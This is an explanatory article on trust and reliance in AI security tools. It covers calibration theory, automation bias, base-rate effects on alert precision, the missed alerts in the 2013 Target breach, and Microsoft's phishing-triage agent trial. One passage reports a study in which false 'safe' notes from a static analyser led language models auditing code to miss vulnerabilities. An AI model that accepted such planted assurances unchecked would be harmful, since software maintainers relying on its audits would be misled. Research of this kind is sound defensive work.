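# Trust in AI security tools: technical assurance, human psychology and calibrated reliance

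## Trust, reliance and how to tell whether they are deserved

AI security tools use machine learning to judge whether something is a threat. They analyse emails, logins, network traffic, software code and, in some schools, camera footage. Security staff, software maintainers and school officials then decide how to respond. They can make mistakes by following a tool that is wrong or ignoring one that is right. Research on trust in these tools examines why people rely on them and when that reliance is deserved. Most of its vocabulary comes from older studies of pilots, ship crews and factory operators who worked with automatic controls, and from organisational psychology research on trust between colleagues.

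### Security operations and the place of AI in them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates signs of attack. It works from records of who logged in and from where, which programs ran, and which machines exchanged data. Detection tools search these records and raise an alert when something may be an attack. An analyst then does triage, which means deciding which alerts are real and which to investigate first. If an investigation confirms an attack, the team responds, for example by blocking a web domain or cutting a laptop off from the network.

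AI is now used in every one of these steps. Hubbard (2026), in *The Augmented Analyst*, describes products that detect when a firewall has silently stopped recording, write new detection rules on request, and divide the analysis of a suspicious email among several AI agents, with one checking the text for scam language while others examine attachments and links. In triage, a model can use more context than an analyst can remember, such as which servers face customers and which users have special access, to rank alerts. During an investigation, it can suggest the next question to ask, such as which users logged in to a machine over the past seven days. Some systems also act, choosing their own tools and repeating steps until they reach a goal. Hubbard teaches SOC analysts and writes as an enthusiast, and the article gives no error rates for these products. It leaves people to approve high-stakes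 actions and check important results. Outside the SOC, developers use language models to audit source code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use to get in.

The SANS Institute, a training organisation for security professionals, surveys SOC staff every year. SANS (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools and 36% have integrated them into a defined workflow. The survey drew 444 responses from analysts, administrators and managers in the United States, Europe, Asia and Canada. The full report, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), gives the same percentages as shares of respondents, which is the safer reading because colleagues from one SOC could each have answered. That leaves 43% who use the tools outside any defined workflow. Crowley's *How to Implement an AI Security Operations Center* gives a figure of 40% for this group in the 2025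 survey, so the share changed little even though the products developed quickly that year.

These figures are broad, because the survey asked whether AI or machine learning was a defined part of operations, and a "yes" could mean a filter inside a purchased product or a chatbot that the whole team consults. They still show how much individual analysts have to decide alone. Crowley describes analysts using AI on their own, often with no organisational structure for validating its output. The most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's product without customising it. Teams depend heavily on alerts in any case. 86% of respondents said that alerts from endpoint security, the software that guards laptops and servers, trigger a response from their team, compared with 63% for evidence that staff find by hunting for threats. Crowley concludes that the biggest risk from AI in a SOC lies more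 with the analyst who trusts a bad tool than with the tool itself.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Acting on that warning requires precise terms, because "trust" in everyday speech can mean an opinion, a decision or sometimes praise for the tool. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the tool deserves reliance for a given task.

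Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can easily occur separately. An analyst on a night shift might have 200 alerts in the queue and a tool that marks 180 of them harmless. The analyst distrusts the tool after seeing it miss an intrusion the month before, but has time to investigate only 20 alerts and so closes the other 180, relying on the tool without trusting it. Lee and See mention the reverse case, in which operators trust an automatic aid and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on. A new detector that catches 95% of malicious attachments is trustworthy for that job on the day it arrives, before anyone in the team has formed a view of it.

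This distinction matters in practice. A manager who sees the night-shift analyst closing alerts without looking might order a course on the dangers of over-trust. The course would change nothing, since the analyst already has a low opinion of the tool, but more staff or fewer alerts would help. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, similarly note that people can cooperate with colleagues they do not trust, for example because they have no alternative. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party, which makes it an intention. Lee and See's slightly different later definition treats trust as an attitude, which comes one step earlier in a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. They prefer the earlier step because workload, self-confidence and lack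 of time all affect whether an attitude leads to an act, and a definition based on the act would confuse these factors with trust.

Mayer and colleagues reduced the many factors proposed in the literature for why one party seems trustworthy to another to three: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is the set of skills that lets a party get results in a particular domain. It does not carry over to other domains, so a firm may trust a technician with an analysis but not with a call to an important customer. Integrity means that the party keeps to principles the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence means that the party wants to do that person good, apart from any profit to itself. The three can vary independently. For example, a mentor with great skill and a reputation for integrity may have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be wise not to admit mistakes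 to the mentor.

Benevolence is hard to apply to software. Mayer and colleagues wrote about parties that seem to act with volition, and a phishing filter has no intentions. Lee and See therefore match the three grounds for trust to three kinds of information about a machine. Performance, the counterpart of ability, is what the automation does and how reliably. Process, the counterpart of integrity, is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose, which replaces benevolence, is what the designer built the automation to do and whether the operator is using it for that. A SOC can ask how many attacks the tool caught last quarter, which log entries led to today's verdict, and whether the vendor built it for networks like this one. The vendor's motives also matter here, since a seller has reasons to describe the product's record favourably.

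Trust is less likely to collapse when it rests on several of these grounds than when it rests on one. An analyst who knows only that a tool "is right 95% of the time" has no way to explain a glaring mistake. An analyst who also knows that the tool cannot open encrypted attachments will understand why it got one wrong, and will keep using it for everything else.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See's central idea is that trust should match what the automation can do, a match they call calibration. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust, or under-trust, is trust that falls short of them. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, so someone who trusts an excellent detector and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment.

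Trust calibration in the full sense means matching trust to trustworthiness case by case. A hypothetical email filter shows why the refinements matter. Suppose it correctly classifies 98% of emails with attachments and 70% of text-only emails, and that the two kinds are equally common. Its overall accuracy is 84%. An analyst who gives every verdict 84% trust is well calibrated on average, but trusts the filter too little on emails with attachments and too much on text-only emails. If attackers then change their methods and the filter's accuracy on emails with attachments drops, the analyst should trust it less that same week, but only on those emails.

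It is harder to tell whether reliance is deserved with general-purpose AI than with a cockpit instrument. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they succeed at some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones. Analysts therefore need evidence about the specific task they want to delegate. People commonly infer that a tool that does a hard task well can be trusted with an easier one, but that inference fails when capabilities are jagged.

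People adjust their trust to evidence, but unevenly. In the experiments that Lee and See review, faults in one controller lowered trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones, so trust was appropriately specific. But a system's worst behaviour affected trust more than its ordinary behaviour. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, because operators could learn to work around the constant error. When automation was unreliable at first and later improved, trust and reliance stayed lower than the improvement warranted. Lee and See suggest a feedback loop in which people stop using a system they distrust and so never see it do well.

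Their advice to designers begins "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust". They recommend showing the tool's past performance and how it depends on the situation, and revealing intermediate results in a form operators can follow. They also warn that the most accurate algorithm may be so complex that nobody can tell when to rely on it, and that a simpler, less capable one may then give better results once a person is working with it. Whether this is true of a given security tool has to be tested, because a large enough gain in accuracy would outweigh the loss of understanding.

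### Relying too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard names for the behaviour in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use of automation that would have helped. Their third term, abuse, is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how it affects the people left in charge. They say in their abstract that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the real event is. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

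Two psychological tendencies underlie these failures. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst disconnects a healthy server on a tool's recommendation. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when an analyst scrolls past an intruder's login because no alert fired. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it errs less often than the person does.

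The evidence in Lee and See's review suggests that trusting people are not especially prone to automation bias. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. Working conditions seem to matter more. Operators with several tasks at once monitored reliable automation poorly, and this result held for highly experienced pilots and for rare faults. In a flight simulation, handing one monitoring task back to the participants for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures.

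The user of a security tool can also be a language model. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested models that audit code with the help of a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it. The models received C and C++ functions, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version, with notes from the analyser attached. Some notes were true, some were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and some were false alarms that an existing check was missing. Across 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations, false assurances cut the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

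Warnings in the instructions did not reliably fix this. Checking each note in a separate step and then showing the model which notes had failed raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. The functions were short and self-contained, so the size of the effect in a full code base is unknown. The direction of the effect is still informative, because an assurance tends to end the kind of search that an alarm prompts.

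### Counting errors

A false positive is something harmless that a tool flags as a threat, and a false negative is a threat that it misses. Vendors often quote two measures based on these errors: precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats, and recall, the share of real threats that the tool flags. Both depend on the threshold for flagging, which the tool's makers or users set. A lower threshold usually catches more threats but also produces more false positives. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats.

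Suppose a filter checks 1,000 emails, of which 100 are malicious, a base rate of 10%. It flags 120 emails, and 90 of those are malicious. Its precision is 90/120, or 75%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%. With 30 false positives and 10 false negatives, it classifies 960 emails correctly, an accuracy of 96%. That figure makes the filter look better than it is, since a filter that flagged nothing would classify 900 correctly. At lower base rates, accuracy is even more misleading and, other things equal, precision falls.

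These numbers describe the tool. To learn whether people rely on it well, evaluators have to record both whether its advice was correct and whether the person followed it, which gives four possible outcomes. Following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice are the good outcomes. Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and following incorrect advice is over-reliance.

Organisations seldom have all four counts. They usually have an acceptance rate, the share of advice that staff follow, because software logs it automatically. Suppose a tool judges each of 100 alerts to be either a threat or harmless, and 80 of its verdicts are correct. Two analysts, Ana and Ben, each see all 100 verdicts and accept 80. When they reject a verdict, they act on the opposite one.

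| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice taken | 76 | 64 |
| Right advice refused | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong advice taken | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong advice refused | 16 | 4 |
| Advice accepted in total | 80 | 80 |
| Correct final decisions | 92 | 68 |

Ana accepts 95% of the tool's right advice and 20% of its wrong advice. Her trust follows the tool's trustworthiness from case to case, so together they are right more often than the tool alone, which is right 80% of the time. Ben accepts 80% of both the right and the wrong advice, so his acceptance doesn't depend on whether the tool is right, and his decisions are less accurate than the tool's. Both accept 80% of the advice overall, so a dashboard of acceptance rates would show them as identical. It might even make Ben look perfectly calibrated, because his acceptance rate matches the tool's accuracy.

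The reason is simple algebra. Let p be the share of advice that is right, r the share of right advice that a person accepts, and w the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. Then

acceptance rate = p × r + (1 − p) × w

This is one equation with two unknowns, r and w, and calibration depends on the gap between them. With p and the acceptance rate both at 80%, w can be anything from 0 to 100%. Across that range, r falls from 100% to 75%, and the share of correct final decisions falls from 100% to 60%. Telling these cases apart requires an independent record of which advice was right. In security, that record often arrives late, or never, as when nobody discovers an intrusion. Even the four counts don't separate reliance from agreement, since someone who reached the same verdict before seeing the tool's has agreed with it without relying on it.

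Ben's case also shows that taking wrong advice does not by itself prove over-trust. If Ben cannot tell good verdicts from bad, he would do best to accept all 100 and be right 80 times. Lee and See likewise allow that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though it leads to some wrong outcomes. Ana does better than she would by accepting every verdict only because she has some way to tell them apart. She might have verifiability, meaning that she can confirm an output quickly without redoing the work, for example by opening the one log entry that the tool cites, or she might have assurance, which is evidence, gathered before or during use, that the tool will behave as claimed. If a test showed that the tool fails on a certain kind of alert, she could reject its verdicts on those alerts.

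### When errors cost different amounts

The comparison so far counts every mistake as equal. In security they rarely are. Investigating a harmless alert takes some minutes of an analyst's time, and missing a real one may cost a company its customer records. Call the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a false negative C_FN, and let p now stand for the probability that a given case is a real threat. Treating the case as a threat has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since the effort goes to waste only if the case is harmless. Passing it as harmless has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Treating it as a threat is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

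p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a needless investigation and a missed attack cost the same, the threshold for investigating an alert is a 50% chance that it is real. If the investigation costs $50 and the missed attack costs $4,950, the threshold is 50/5,000, or 1%. An analyst is then right to investigate an alert with a 3% chance of being real, even if 30 such alerts in a row turn out to be harmless. An observer might wrongly conclude from those false alarms that the analyst trusts the detector too much.

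The same costs change the comparison between Ana and Ben. Suppose that 16 of the tool's 20 errors were false alarms and the other four were real attacks it passed as harmless. Ana rejected all the false alarms but accepted the four wrong all-clears, while Ben accepted the false alarms and rejected the wrong all-clears. Suppose also that the correct advice they rejected was all all-clears, so rejecting it led only to needless investigations. Ana's mistakes then cost $20,000, for four missed attacks at $4,950 each and four needless investigations at $50 each. Ben's cost $1,600, for 32 needless investigations. Ana made 8 errors to Ben's 32, but hers cost more than twelve times as much. Her trust was well placed when the tool reported a threat and much too high when it reported that something was harmless. Neither her acceptance rate nor her total of correct decisions would show this difference.

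The rule compares only two actions, and it assumes that the team has time for every investigation it recommends, which a SOC with 200 alerts and one analyst does not. The costs are estimates, and the estimate for a missed attack is often little better than a guess. The probability must also be sound. If it comes from a model, the model needs confidence calibration, which means that its stated probabilities match how often it is right.

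C_FP also depends on what happens after the flag, and therefore on the tool's authority, meaning what it may do without a person's approval, such as closing an alert or blocking a machine. Opening a ticket for an analyst costs $50 if the alarm is false. Disconnecting a payment server for an hour might cost $4,950, as much as the missed attack in the example, so the threshold for disconnecting it would be 50%, compared with 1% for opening a ticket. An alert with a 10% chance of being real would then justify opening a ticket, but not letting the tool disconnect the server by itself.

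## Ignored alarms: the Target breach and the cost of false alerts

In late 2013, criminals stole the payment card details of about 40 million customers of Target, then the third-largest retailer in the United States. Target's malware detector raised alerts as the thieves installed the software that would carry the data out, but the company's security staff did not stop them. The detector, made by FireEye, automatically opened suspicious files inside an isolated virtual computer and monitored their behavior. Unlike a language model, it could not answer questions about its verdicts, but the people who received its alerts had to decide, as analysts do today, whether one alert among hundreds deserved their time.

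### What the detector flagged, and when

The fullest public chronology is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff compiled it from press reports and experts' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation. Their account of the alerts relies on a Bloomberg Businessweek article, which the Star Tribune of Minneapolis noted quoted mostly unnamed sources. Target confirmed the article's central point the day it appeared.

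At least two months before the breach, the attackers sent infected emails to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor with remote access to Target's network for billing and project management, and stole its login details. They entered Target's network on 12 November. Between 15 and 28 November, they tested a program on a small number of cash registers. It copied card data from a register's memory while the data was still unencrypted. By 30 November, they had installed it on most of the registers. How they got from a billing system to the registers remained unclear.

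To get the data out, the thieves installed three variants of a second program on a Target server on 30 November, and they updated it twice around midnight between 2 and 3 December. FireEye's system raised an urgent alert at each installation. Target's Symantec antivirus software had already detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. Security staff in Bangalore received the FireEye alerts on 30 November and notified the security operations centre in Minneapolis. FireEye's system gave the threat the generic label "malware.binary", but it had also identified the addresses of the outside servers to which the thieves planned to send the data.

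The transfers began on 2 December, so a response within two days might have kept the card data inside the company. Instead, the thieves moved out 11 gigabytes over two weeks. Target started investigating only on 12 December, when the Justice Department called about suspicious activity on cards used in its stores. By 15 December it had removed the malware from nearly all its registers. The security journalist Brian Krebs broke the story on 18 December, and Target announced the theft the next day.

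Target's chief financial officer, Mulligan (2014), testified in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* that the security operations center (SOC) received signs of the intruders and that its professionals evaluated them, so "ignored" is not quite the right word for what happened to the alerts. A company spokeswoman said the team had decided that the activity "did not warrant immediate follow up". Target was facing dozens of possible lawsuits at the time and had reason to present the decision as a considered one. It did not publish who made the decision, how long it took or what else that person had on screen.

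### The removal feature that Target had turned off

Before the attack, Target's security team had switched off the FireEye function that could delete malware automatically. The Senate staff list this among the missed opportunities. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* quotes two outside consultants who knew FireEye's products and said that the vast majority of its customers did the same. The function was known for mistaking harmless data for malware, which could halt a company's email and web traffic.

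Target had made the common choice to let the tool raise alerts but not delete files. A false alert would take up a few minutes of an analyst's time, while deleting the wrong file could interrupt business in the busiest shopping weeks of the year. That choice is defensible if somebody follows up the alerts. Without that follow-up, the detector, which reportedly cost $1.6 million, raised correct alerts that did not help stop the breach.

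### What the missed alerts cost

The thieves took card data from 40 million card holders and the names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses of 70 million customers. Mulligan testified that at least 12 million people belonged to both groups, so the breach had at most 98 million victims. News reports often put the number at up to 110 million, which counts those people twice. State investigators later counted more than 41 million card accounts and the contact details of more than 60 million customers, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Conn. Leads $18.5M Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach* (2017). The settlement, with 47 states and the District of Columbia, also required Target to separate its card data from the rest of its network.

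Target's own expenses were much larger than the settlement. Advisen, an insurance information company, quotes a quarterly filing in which Target put them at $264 million and expected insurers to cover $90 million of that. At the Senate Commerce Committee hearing where Mulligan testified (*Senate Hearing 113-531*), Senator Claire McCaskill put the cost to banks and credit unions, which had to reissue the cards, at about $200 million. She argued that a company has less incentive to protect data when others bear the loss. Under the cost rule for alerts, a company that counts only its own losses sets the cost of a missed attack too low and will investigate too few alerts.

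Fraud was modest at that stage. Mulligan reported about $2 million of extra fraud on Target's own Visa cards, and Visa's chief risk officer said fewer accounts were affected than the 2 to 5% she would have expected.

### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

Few of the alerts Target's staff received were for real attacks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson showed that when attacks are rare, even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms. His argument uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause (an attack) once its effect (an alert) has appeared.

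Let b be the base rate of malicious events, d the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that it flags. An event is both malicious and flagged with probability b × d. It is both harmless and flagged with probability (1 − b) × f. Those are the only two ways to get an alert, so the detector's precision is

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a company records a million events a day, of which 20 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 20 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 2% of its alerts are real, even though it classifies 99.9% of all events correctly.

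Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 20 malicious events would still have a precision of about 2%. The false-positive rate matters far more:

| Share of harmless events flagged | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 20 | 66% |

Axelsson used the same base rate and concluded that an intrusion detector needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 (the last row of the table) before its alerts deserve much trust.

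Target's numbers were larger. Its systems logged more than a billion events a day. Its tools narrowed these to a few hundred for the SOC to review, and staff opened dozens of cases from those. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a billion events would have produced a million false alerts a day. If "a few hundred" means 300, Target's tools passed on only about one event in three million, and the SOC still had a long queue.

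*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would work nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year, for each real one. One SOC can't represent all of them, but this shows that the worked example's assumption of 2% is not unusually pessimistic.

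### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People who hear many false alarms respond less to later alarms. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). Students worked on a demanding main task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. For example, they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were genuine. The other 10% or so answered nearly all or nearly none.

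Matching is a poor strategy for a person who cannot tell true alarms from false ones, even though it looks like well-calibrated trust. It fails for the same reason that Ben's decisions were less accurate than his tool's. With the costs from the earlier example, an alert is worth investigating if the chance that it is real is above 1%, so an analyst should open every alert at a precision of 2%. An analyst who matched would open only one in fifty. This is an extrapolation, because the students' alarms were never that unreliable, but it gives an idea of how many alerts worth investigating a person's natural response could leave unopened.

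People also miss rare things when they are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Sawyer and Hancock found a similar pattern with malicious emails in *Hacking the Human* (2018), where participants handled a simulated inbox and did worst when attacks made up 1% of the messages. They called this a paradox of prevalence, because a defence that automatically blocks most attacks makes the remaining ones rarer and so easier to overlook.

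These two failures need different remedies. The students in the alarm experiment decided not to respond, so a more reliable alarm should help them. The volunteers who missed tools were looking at every picture, so telling them to take alarms seriously would not have helped. Either failure could explain why an analyst opens a "malware.binary" alert, finds nothing striking and closes it.

A third line of research concerns algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five experiments in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do or how many air passengers each US state had. Participants chose whether to stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. Those who had first seen the model's forecasts and results chose it less often than those who had not,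 even when they had seen it beat the human. Choosing the human cost participants money, since the human forecasts contained 15 to 29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90 to 97% more in the airline task.

The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In other experiments, people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, so people do not dislike algorithms in general. SOC analysts, however, see their tools err every day, which is the condition under which Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion. Their experiments fit the Target case only loosely, because an analyst cannot read a billion log entries instead of using a detector. Analysts who distrust a detector usually review its alerts more slowly or less thoroughly, and they can keep doing so long after the fault that caused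 the distrust.

### Alert fatigue in security teams

Security staff call the combined effect alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues define it by three measurements: the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody makes a decision on, and how much an analyst's accuracy falls over a shift. Fatigue sets in when at least one of these exceeds what the site can tolerate.

The best-known account from analysts is *99% False Positives* by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), which predates the spread of language models in SOCs. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. Many of the alarms that analysts called false were what the researchers call benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects an activity that has a legitimate explanation in that organisation. For example, an administrator's scheduled network scan looks like an intruder's because it does the same thing. Better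 scan detection will not remove this kind of alert, because the tool or the analyst needs information about the administrator's schedule to tell the two apart.

Figures on how many alerts go unhandled come mostly from vendors. Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection* surveyed 2,000 analysts and reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day, with 67% left unaddressed. Prophet Security, which sells AI that investigates alerts, surveyed security leaders in 2025 and reported 960 alerts a day, with 40% left uninvestigated. Both companies profit when people believe that human teams cannot cope. Vectra's daily total is also more than four times Prophet's, which suggests that the respondents were counting different things. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many teams leave alerts untouched, but their estimates of how many are weak.

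### Were Target's analysts careless?

The two consultants who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer did not think Target's staff had failed to do their job, even though the staff had a correct warning in front of them. They believed that Target probably received hundreds of such alerts a day, and said that a generic label gave staff little reason to single one out. Neither claimed to have seen Target's queue, but their guess is consistent with Mulligan's testimony about a few hundred events a day from all tools together.

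At a precision of 2%, an analyst who dismisses a single generic alert after a quick look will be right 49 times out of 50. Dismissal looks like a worse decision in hindsight because everyone now knows which alert was real.

But two products from different makers flagged the same Target server within days of each other, and FireEye's system flagged it repeatedly. Suppose the first alert has a 2% chance of being real, and a second detector of the same quality, which makes errors independently of the first, also flags the server. Genuine malware is 990 times as likely as harmless software to trigger the second detector (99% against 0.1%), so the chance of a real attack rises to about 95%. In practice, detectors often make the same mistakes, and the attackers had disguised their program as a legitimate management tool that could have fooled both. If malware is only ten times as likely as harmless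 software to trigger the second alert, the chance is still about 17%, which is ample reason to investigate the server.

The volume was also manageable for a company of Target's size. Spending ten minutes on each of 300 alerts takes 50 hours, or six to seven analysts on eight-hour shifts. Low precision is therefore a much better excuse for quickly dismissing one alert than for failing to connect several. Whether that failure was any one person's fault depends on whether anybody in Minneapolis could see both products' alerts side by side, which the public record does not show. When an organisation sends related warnings to separate queues, even diligent staff can fail to connect them.

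### Changes that help and changes that hide alerts

The Target case most directly supports grouping alerts as a remedy. If software had joined the Symantec and FireEye alerts into a single case about one server, the analyst would have had one much more credible warning to read instead of several separate alerts. Ndichu and colleagues describe systems that do this by reconstructing an attack from its separate traces. Grouping works best when an attack leaves several traces, so it is least effective against an intruder who takes one quiet step. A wrong grouping can also hide a real alert among harmless ones.

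Local context raises precision without any change to the detector. The address of an unfamiliar outside server reveals little by itself, but Target could have kept a list of the outside servers its machines were allowed to send files to. The Senate Commerce Committee staff suggested such a list and noted that at least one of the thieves' servers was in Russia. A rule that flagged transfers at unusual hours would have found nothing, though, because the thieves sent data out only between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., when Target's network was busy.

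Some of Target's later changes reduced its dependence on alerts because they work without an analyst having to pick the right one out of a queue. Target sped up the installation of software on its registers that lets only approved programs run, and it extended two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password.

Filters, including the AI products that now remove false alarms before an analyst sees them, are harder to judge. In the worked example, 20 of the 1,020 alerts were real. A good filter might remove 900 false alerts and two real ones, leaving 118 alerts, of which 18 (15%) are real. A crude rule that mutes alerts regardless of whether they are real could also leave 118, but only about two would be real, and precision would still be 2%. The queues would be equally short, and the analysts would probably be equally relieved. Ndichu and colleagues list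 such blanket suppression rules, along with skimming by severity score, among the ways tired analysts cope, and warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

The length of the queue therefore cannot show whether a filter works. Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how far a filter shortens the queue at a fixed rate of missed attacks, and testing it on alerts newer than those it learned from. Few of the 87 core studies in their survey come from working SOCs, so most published results are weak evidence of how a filter would perform in one. A team can do part of the test itself by investigating a random sample of the alerts its filter removes. The sample has to be large. The crude rule in the example mutes 902 alerts, about 18 of them real, so an analyst who checked 50 would expect to find only one real alert.

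## Wrong "safe" verdicts: Microsoft's phishing experiment

People who spot-check the cases an AI tool has cleared usually know its verdict. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured how much that knowledge matters in an experiment at Microsoft. Bono asked 167 professional security analysts to sort emails that employees had reported as possible phishing. Some had help from an AI agent, and Bono had planted errors in its verdicts. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email safe, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those who worked without AI.

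Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, the Security Copilot Phishing Triage Agent. He recommends letting it close the emails it classifies as safe without anyone reading them. His published data are detailed enough to check that recommendation.

### How the experiment worked

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors to see how people respond to them. He changed the agent's verdict on malicious emails to "not malicious" and replaced its explanation with one that suited a harmless email. For example, a malicious email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation the agent had written for a harmless Microsoft 365 message. He made sure that nothing in the new explanations obviously contradicted the emails. This produced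 ten false "safe" verdicts, and he made five false "malicious" verdicts in a similar way.

Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent flagged five, one of them wrongly, and called the other 20 safe, although one of those was malicious. Its precision and recall on these emails were therefore both 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples.

The control group of 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The informed group of 56 saw the five flagged emails first and then the 20 "safe" ones, each with the agent's verdict and a short explanation. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which matched the queue exactly. A third group of 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but did not know that an AI had arranged them. Bono excluded 13 people who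 scored below 40% and reports that this did not change the overall findings.

For each email, analysts could open a folder with screenshots, the email's text, its links and safe copies of its attachments. They then chose "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not go back. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, because a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. Bono multiplied each analyst's accuracy percentile by their speed percentile, then paid $85 to the top tenth and $35 to anyone who made an honest effort but finished outside the top 30%.

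### Productivity

Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure compares controls who read a whole queue with informed analysts who read only the emails the agent flags. At Microsoft's rate of about 12% malicious, a person who reads everything opens eight or nine emails for each malicious one, and a perfect agent would filter out all the others. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping the "safe" emails and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

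The figure of 6.5 is for an agent that never errs, and the agent made no errors on the original 93 emails. But only 11 of those emails were malicious, and an agent with a true recall of 76% would still have a 5% chance of catching all 11. For an agent with 80% precision and recall, Bono's figure is 5.0, or 3.1 if 20% of the emails are malicious.

None of these figures counts the attacks that the agent misses. Bono calculates the informed analysts' productivity as

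true positives per minute = (agent's precision × share of its correct alarms that analysts confirm) / minutes per flagged email

The formula doesn't include the agent's recall, so an agent that flagged only one malicious email in ten would get the same score at the same precision. Bono reports recall separately. With the 80% agent, the analysts' recall was 70%, because the agent flagged 80% of the attacks and the analysts confirmed 88% of those. The control group's recall was 79%. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono puts the difference at 4 percentage points, finds it statistically insignificant and concludes that the productivity gains carry "no protection costs". But with a p-value of 0.497, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 8, so the experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Precision clearly improved, since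 88% of the emails that analysts called malicious were malicious, compared with 42% without the agent.

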